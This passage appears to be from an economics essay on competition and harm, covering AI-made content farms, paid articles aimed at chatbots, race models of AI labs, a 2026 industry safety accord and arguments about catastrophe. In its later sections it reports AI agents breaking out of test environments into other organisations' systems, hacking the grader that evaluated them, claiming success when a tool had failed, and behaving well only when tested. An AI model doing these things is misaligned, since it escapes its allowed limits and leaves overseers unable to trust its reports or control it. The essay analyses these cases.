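Influencers have the most direct reason to optimise for views, because platforms pay for them. Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-made images. Together the pages had drawn hundreds of millions of reactions, and one of their images was among the most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. Many posts didn't say the images were AI-made, and commenters often thought they were real. Facebook's ranking software also recommended the posts to people who didn't follow the pages, so it did much to determine which images spread.

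The best available count for YouTube comes from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software. In late 2025 it examined 15,000 popular channels, the top 100 in each country, and classed 278 of them, just under 2%, as consisting entirely of low-quality AI videos. It estimated that these channels together earned about $117 million a year. Kapwing also found that 104 of the first 500 short videos YouTube showed to a new account were AI-made, though one account is a small sample. Low-quality videos are not necessarily deceptive, so these figures are better evidence of how well mass production pays than of how much deception there is.

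By March 2025 the YouTube channel Screen Culture had posted 23 fake trailers for a single forthcoming Marvel film, mixing real footage with AI-made scenes. Each new version was another attempt to rank highest in YouTube's search results, and some ranked above the official trailer. The entertainment site Deadline reported that several Hollywood studios had asked YouTube to send them the advertising revenue from such videos instead of having the videos removed, so the companies best placed to expose the deception were profiting from it. After Deadline's report, YouTube stopped paying the channel, and in December it shut the channel down.

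The channel competed with the official trailer and other imitators for the same searches, and its owners knew what they were making and chose to make it. Press coverage prompted the platform to cut off the channel's revenue.

The platforms have also tightened their general rules. In July 2025 YouTube clarified that mass-produced, repetitive videos don't qualify for payments, and Meta said accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's work would get less reach and lose payments. These rules cover repetition and copying, so an influencer who tunes a model to write original posts with invented details would comply as long as each post was different.

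Some vendors now publish paid articles in the hope that AI chatbots will draw on them when recommending products, a trade called generative engine optimisation. *GEOHunter* (2026) ordered two articles from one vendor to promote a company that didn't exist, then used the accounts that published them to trace more of the vendor's network. The vendor accepted the fictitious client, which suggests that it was not checking what it published.

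Paying for articles gets round the promise that adverts won't influence a chatbot's answers. OpenAI can keep the adverts it sells separate from what ChatGPT writes, but a seller who pays for articles never deals with OpenAI. If such articles start to get rivals' products into chatbots' answers, a shop that buys none could drop out of the recommendations, however good its watch cases are. An assistant that checked claims against makers' specifications would remove much of the incentive to buy articles, and developers have a reason to build one because bad recommendations would eventually drive users away.

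## Competition between AI developers and the step to catastrophic risk

The companies that train AI models also compete with one another. They can become less cautious by testing a model less thoroughly or spending less time making it safe before they build a stronger one. The harm to others can be far greater than in advertising. At worst it is a catastrophe, such as people losing control of an AI system that can do damage worldwide.

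A catastrophe would also ruin the developer, which gives it a selfish reason for caution that the watch-case seller lacks. But a company worth $2 trillion can lose at most $2 trillion, while other people could lose their lives. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that President Trump and others cite civil or criminal liability as a reason to expect safe AI. Liability may work for ordinary accidents, but no company could pay for the harm from a catastrophe, which makes this an extreme case of Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

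### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early and influential model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its progress is its skill minus *s*, and the team with the most progress wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

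Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and each thinks a rival's success is no better than a disaster. The team behind will cut its safety almost to zero if that lets it win, because a small chance of success is better than none. The leader then can't raise its own safety above 0.2 without losing its lead, so the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. A leader who was ahead by 1 could choose complete safety and still win. If each team were as happy with the other's success as with its own, neither would reduce its safety.

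Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. Better information can also increase it, because a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises two other models from the same year. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, the industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed when more labs share the pool. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that face a common risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, presumably because each would be destroying its own future.

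Fudenberg and Koh also found that firms struggle to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. This seems to contradict the 2016 model's finding that information makes a race more dangerous. The results probably differ because teams in that model choose their precautions only once, so they can only react to a close rival by taking fewer precautions. Firms that interact repeatedly can use the same information to check that a rival is keeping to the agreed pace.

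### Separating the prize from the shared danger

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how much faster labs develop AI when they compete than they would under a common rule, and why. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between research on stronger models and serving customers.

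Spending more shortens the takeoff period, which leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. In the baseline, a year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later stage. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all the labs. If they survive, each has a valuable business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. An early lab is more likely to win that prize, and one with a year's lead over two evenly matched rivals wins it 55% of the time.

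Labs hurry for two reasons besides ordinary impatience. One is the contest for the prize, since a lab that speeds up takes winning odds from its rivals even though the prize gets no bigger. The other is that a lab that speeds up endangers every lab's business but counts only the danger to its own. Let *V* be the amount of danger that the industry would avoid by taking one more month. Racing labs stop slowing down at the point where

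*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount for receiving money later, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 7.5% and *π* = ½, the right-hand side is about 8.3%. A common rule that maximises the labs' total payoff stops only when *V* falls to *r*, or 0.25%.

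If all three labs work at full speed, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 25%. If one lab takes an extra month, the chance rises to about 25.7%, which raises the expected value of that lab's future earnings by about 2.8%. But the delay lowers that value by 0.25% because the money comes later, and by another 2.5% because the lab is less likely to win the prize. The gain and the loss cancel, so the lab doesn't slow down. If all three labs took the month together, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise to about 27%. No lab would become less likely to win, and each would lose only the 0.25% from being paid later.

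| Arrangement | Computing power spent on stronger models | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
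| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would put half their computing power into stronger models, then chose the value of *κ* that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how large the reward for arriving early would have to be to explain labs racing this fast. The figures are not forecasts, and the model doesn't show that labs would do so.

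The common rule is also less realistic than the contrast between 18 and 69 months suggests. Labs would spend almost nothing on stronger models while their computing power kept doubling every six months. After 69 months they would have nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start, and it is hard to see why they would keep buying more. The version that allows a year's delay is closer to what a government might try, and it still reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

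The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab already counts all the danger it adds, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The contest and the labs' disregard for some of the danger multiply each other, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every benefit of speed, including the prize.

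With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's share falls to 69% or 20%, depending on the order. If that chance were below about 12%, the labs would put more than half their computing power into stronger models even if speed didn't help them win. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though these would be higher if they assumed a full-speed takeoff. Someone who thinks the danger is small therefore has less reason to blame the prize for the speed of development.

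Gan's formula implies that a single lab would choose the same pace as the common rule. The lab has a reason for restraint because it would lose its own business in a catastrophe, unlike a monopolist selling watch cases, whose customers bore the harm. But the model counts only the labs' losses, so the pace under either a common rule or a monopoly might still be too fast if everyone else's losses were included.

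A lab that slows down alone reduces the chance of catastrophe by about a quarter as much as a common rule that binds every lab. When one lab adopts the rule's pace, the other two reduce their spending on stronger models only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. The careful lab does induce its rivals to slow down a little, unlike Alexander's fish farmer, who cleans up only his own waste. Gan warns that this response depends on the size of the prize, and that in some cases rivals would speed up instead.

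### If every lab published its findings

Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, the labs would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule, even if nobody limited their speed. They would all work from the same level of capability, so none could get ahead and there would be no contest.

Publishing findings would also change how each lab weighs speed against danger. Suppose one of three labs raises its research spending by three percentage points. If it keeps its findings private, it gets the full increase in speed but adds only a third of the danger that all three labs would add by doing the same. If it publishes, its three points raise the industry's average by one point, so it gets a third of the extra speed and a third of the extra danger, which is the same trade-off the industry faces.

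Real publication would fall short of this. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start, and one that holds some research back still has a private reason to hurry. Foreign rivals could also read the findings. In Gan's model, the catastrophe is an AI pursuing the wrong goals, so the model leaves out people who might misuse what the labs publish. No lab would want to publish alone, because its rivals would advance without doing the work, so a publication rule would need enforcement, much as a speed limit would.

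This also differs from letting people download a finished model, which a lab can do without revealing how it made the model. In Tsoy's supply-chain model, freely downloadable AI models generally reduced safety against ordinary errors.

### What developers have promised

Developers have anticipated that a less careful rival might undercut them. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic included a similar exception in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, reasoning that if another developer was already creating a serious risk, the extra risk from Anthropic would be small.

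Dewatripont and Tirole examined the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will". In their model, the excuse fails when an honest seller can keep its customers by cutting its price. An AI developer can cut its price too, but a discount won't recover a lost lead in research. A developer's promise to keep its safeguards only if its rivals keep theirs can restrain those rivals, who know that dropping safeguards may not win them a lasting advantage. The risk is that one careless company then lowers the standard for everyone.

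Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that by September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They agreed on four layers of control:

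- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are.
- An internal team that checks that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later.

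The accord covers testing but not speed, so in Gan's model every lab still has the same reason to hurry. Audits could still lead labs to spend more on safety, so Gan tried raising safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power at every lab. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%, though the labs offset some of the gain by racing harder. With the same safety spending and a common rule on pace, the chance was 4.1%. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish the audits, so customers and investors can't easily reward a company that does well.

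According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings some months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. That is evidence of weak caution, but a company without rivals might also ignore a warning that would delay a product. Basu also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay didn't remove the pressure to show results.

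Mills reports that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion expanding AI over five years, and that the leading labs will have to outpace their competitors to make a profit on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that the companies should stop putting their enormous computing power into improving models, and that employees often ask one another whether they should stop. The money at stake gives managers a motive to hurry, but that isn't evidence of which safety decisions would have been different without competitors.

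### Amodei's call to slow down

Two weeks before the accord, the head of a leading lab asked the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and so worsen the dangers of AI. He gave two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet.

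Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access its own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. The second requires the whole industry to take part, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would require the government's support.

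This fits the race models fairly well. Outside evaluators could reduce the secrecy that makes a slower pace hard to sustain, and a shared limit avoids the problem of one lab slowing down alone. Amodei also addressed an objection that Gan's model makes precise, which is that if delay taught labs nothing about safety, they would not slow down either in a race or under a common rule. Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 for much the same reason, because the AI models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks labs can learn enough from current models that an extra year or two would make a large difference.

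In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed principles for a law, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the limit internally. Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

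### The case for a race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards, because a careful company publishes its safety techniques for others to use and its good practices attract employees whom rivals also want. He calls this a "Race to the Top", by which he doesn't mean building safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so.

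Researchers are well placed to exert this pressure because they know more about a lab's methods than its customers do, and the lab can't easily replace them. They resemble the discerning buyers in *Quality-Ensuring Profits*, whose business the firm needs to keep. Ralph Winter's argument that competition among American states produces a race to the top also depends on informed shareholders.

However, the evidence for the effect is Amodei's own account of his company, and he has an interest in believing it. The mechanism should work best for practices that outsiders can see and rivals can copy cheaply, and less well for slowing down, which is expensive. Amodei himself says that commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is "very real". He also says that his strategy has an awkward side effect, since leading gives a company more influence on others but also speeds up the field.

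Gan's figures suggest that making safety research a quarter more productive through shared techniques would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same pace. But the labs would feel safer and speed up, so the chance would fall only to 66%. On these assumptions, a race to the top is worthwhile but offsets only a small part of the harm from racing.

### Whether safety talk protects incumbents

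Critics suspect that the companies calling for coordination want protection from competition. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that customers can easily switch chatbots, so any lab that pauses development to collect its profits soon loses them to a newer model. The labs could escape this only by agreeing not to compete, which would violate antitrust law and leave the market open to cheap Chinese models. Doctorow suggests that talk of superintelligence may persuade governments to allow such a pact and keep the Chinese models out.

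Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". In the libertarian magazine Reason, Matthew Petti warns that fear of superintelligence is pushing AI towards an unaccountable monopoly. He also warns that a ban on uncontrolled research would deprive the public of the knowledge it needs to defend itself.

Other critics want regulation but don't want the industry to design it. Noah takes this position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), as does Karpf in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale. Amodei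 had compared outside evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

Karpf's point about penalties seems right. An evaluator who finds a problem can report it, but under a voluntary scheme the company decides what to do next. In the earlier formula, evaluators raise *p*, the chance of detection, while *F*, the sanction, stays near zero. Publicity could still drive away staff and customers if the evaluator is free to publish.

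The charge of self-interest is harder to assess, because sincere and cynical developers would ask for much the same thing. Gan's common rule is the pace that maximises the labs' combined payoff, and a cartel would choose the same pace. The two sellers of watch cases also had reason to want a fine that applied to both of them, and it would have helped their customers too. So even if a rule would benefit the incumbents, the danger may be real.

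The terms of an agreement are better evidence. Gan distinguishes standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Even an agreement that covered only pace could raise profits, because companies could sell each model for longer before a better one replaced it. A rule is easier to trust if a public authority sets it, outsiders can check compliance, and new companies can enter on the same terms. Amodei's call for legislation partly answers the critics, but a company that helps write the law can still shape it in its own favour.

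### From false adverts to catastrophe

An invented claim about silicone is much less serious than a loss of human control. The two could be connected if training a model to deceive in one setting makes it dangerous in others. Betley and colleagues found that harmful behavior spread to other settings after they trained a model to write insecure code, but nobody has shown this for models tuned on sales.

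The incident that alarmed Amodei offers a closer connection. According to his account, the OpenAI agents also tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The attack may have had other causes too, but it resembles the shortcut taken by the booking assistant, which claimed success when its tool had failed and so got approval without doing the work. This is the approval half of the race-to-the-bottom argument, and it applies even without a rival developer. Competition matters here mainly through its effect on how much testing a developer does before it lets such agents run, and how long it waits after something goes wrong.

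Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues for a direct link between competition and catastrophe in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs only variation, a way to pass traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions when companies and armies try different models, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest. Hendrycks argues that the systems that spread will tend to be those that take over human roles, gain influence, and deceive when deception helps them. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because an organisation that insists on slower, more restrained systems may lose to one that doesn't.

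This argument extends the one about tuned sales pitches from one model to the whole population of AI systems, so it also depends on which behaviour competition rewards. Farmers have bred dogs and cattle for docility for thousands of years, and buyers of AI could likewise select systems that follow instructions. The evidence from human markets supports this possibility where bad behaviour harms customers and they can see it, as shoppers can with empty shelves. It supports Hendrycks where customers gain from the behaviour or can't detect it. For example, a company may not notice that a model behaves well only when someone is testing it.

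Evolution works through many small variations over many generations, whereas most AI systems descend from a few developers' models. A developer can retrain every copy of its model at once, which no breeder can do with animals. That makes a bad trait easier to remove if the developer knows about it and wants to remove it. But one developer's mistake can also reach millions of users at once.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how replacing people with AI could lead to catastrophe without deception or a sudden seizure of power. Companies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do people's work more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to replace them, and one that refuses falls behind. People then lose their bargaining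 power along with their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these losses could reinforce one another until humans can no longer recover control. For instance, companies that no longer depend on workers could use their wealth to influence the state.

This argument depends more on rivalry than the other does. A monopolist might also replace its workers to save money, but it could afford to keep them, and a state without enemies could keep listening to citizens it no longer needed as soldiers. The argument also has the same structure as Alexander's example of the fish farms on a lake.

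One objection is that people can have power without doing useful work. Pensioners have considerable political influence in most democracies because they vote and own property. Citizens who owned shares in AI companies, or received a guaranteed part of the proceeds, might keep their influence the same way. The reply is that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and who expect to be pensioners themselves one day. No country has yet tested whether voting and property rights survive when hardly anyone's work is needed.

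A second objection is that AI systems that really serve their users could warn them about the loss of influence and help them organise against it. A warning alone would not have helped the fish farmers, who already understood their problem and needed a way to hold one another to an agreement. AI might make such agreements easier by checking that everyone keeps to them, if the parties could trust it.
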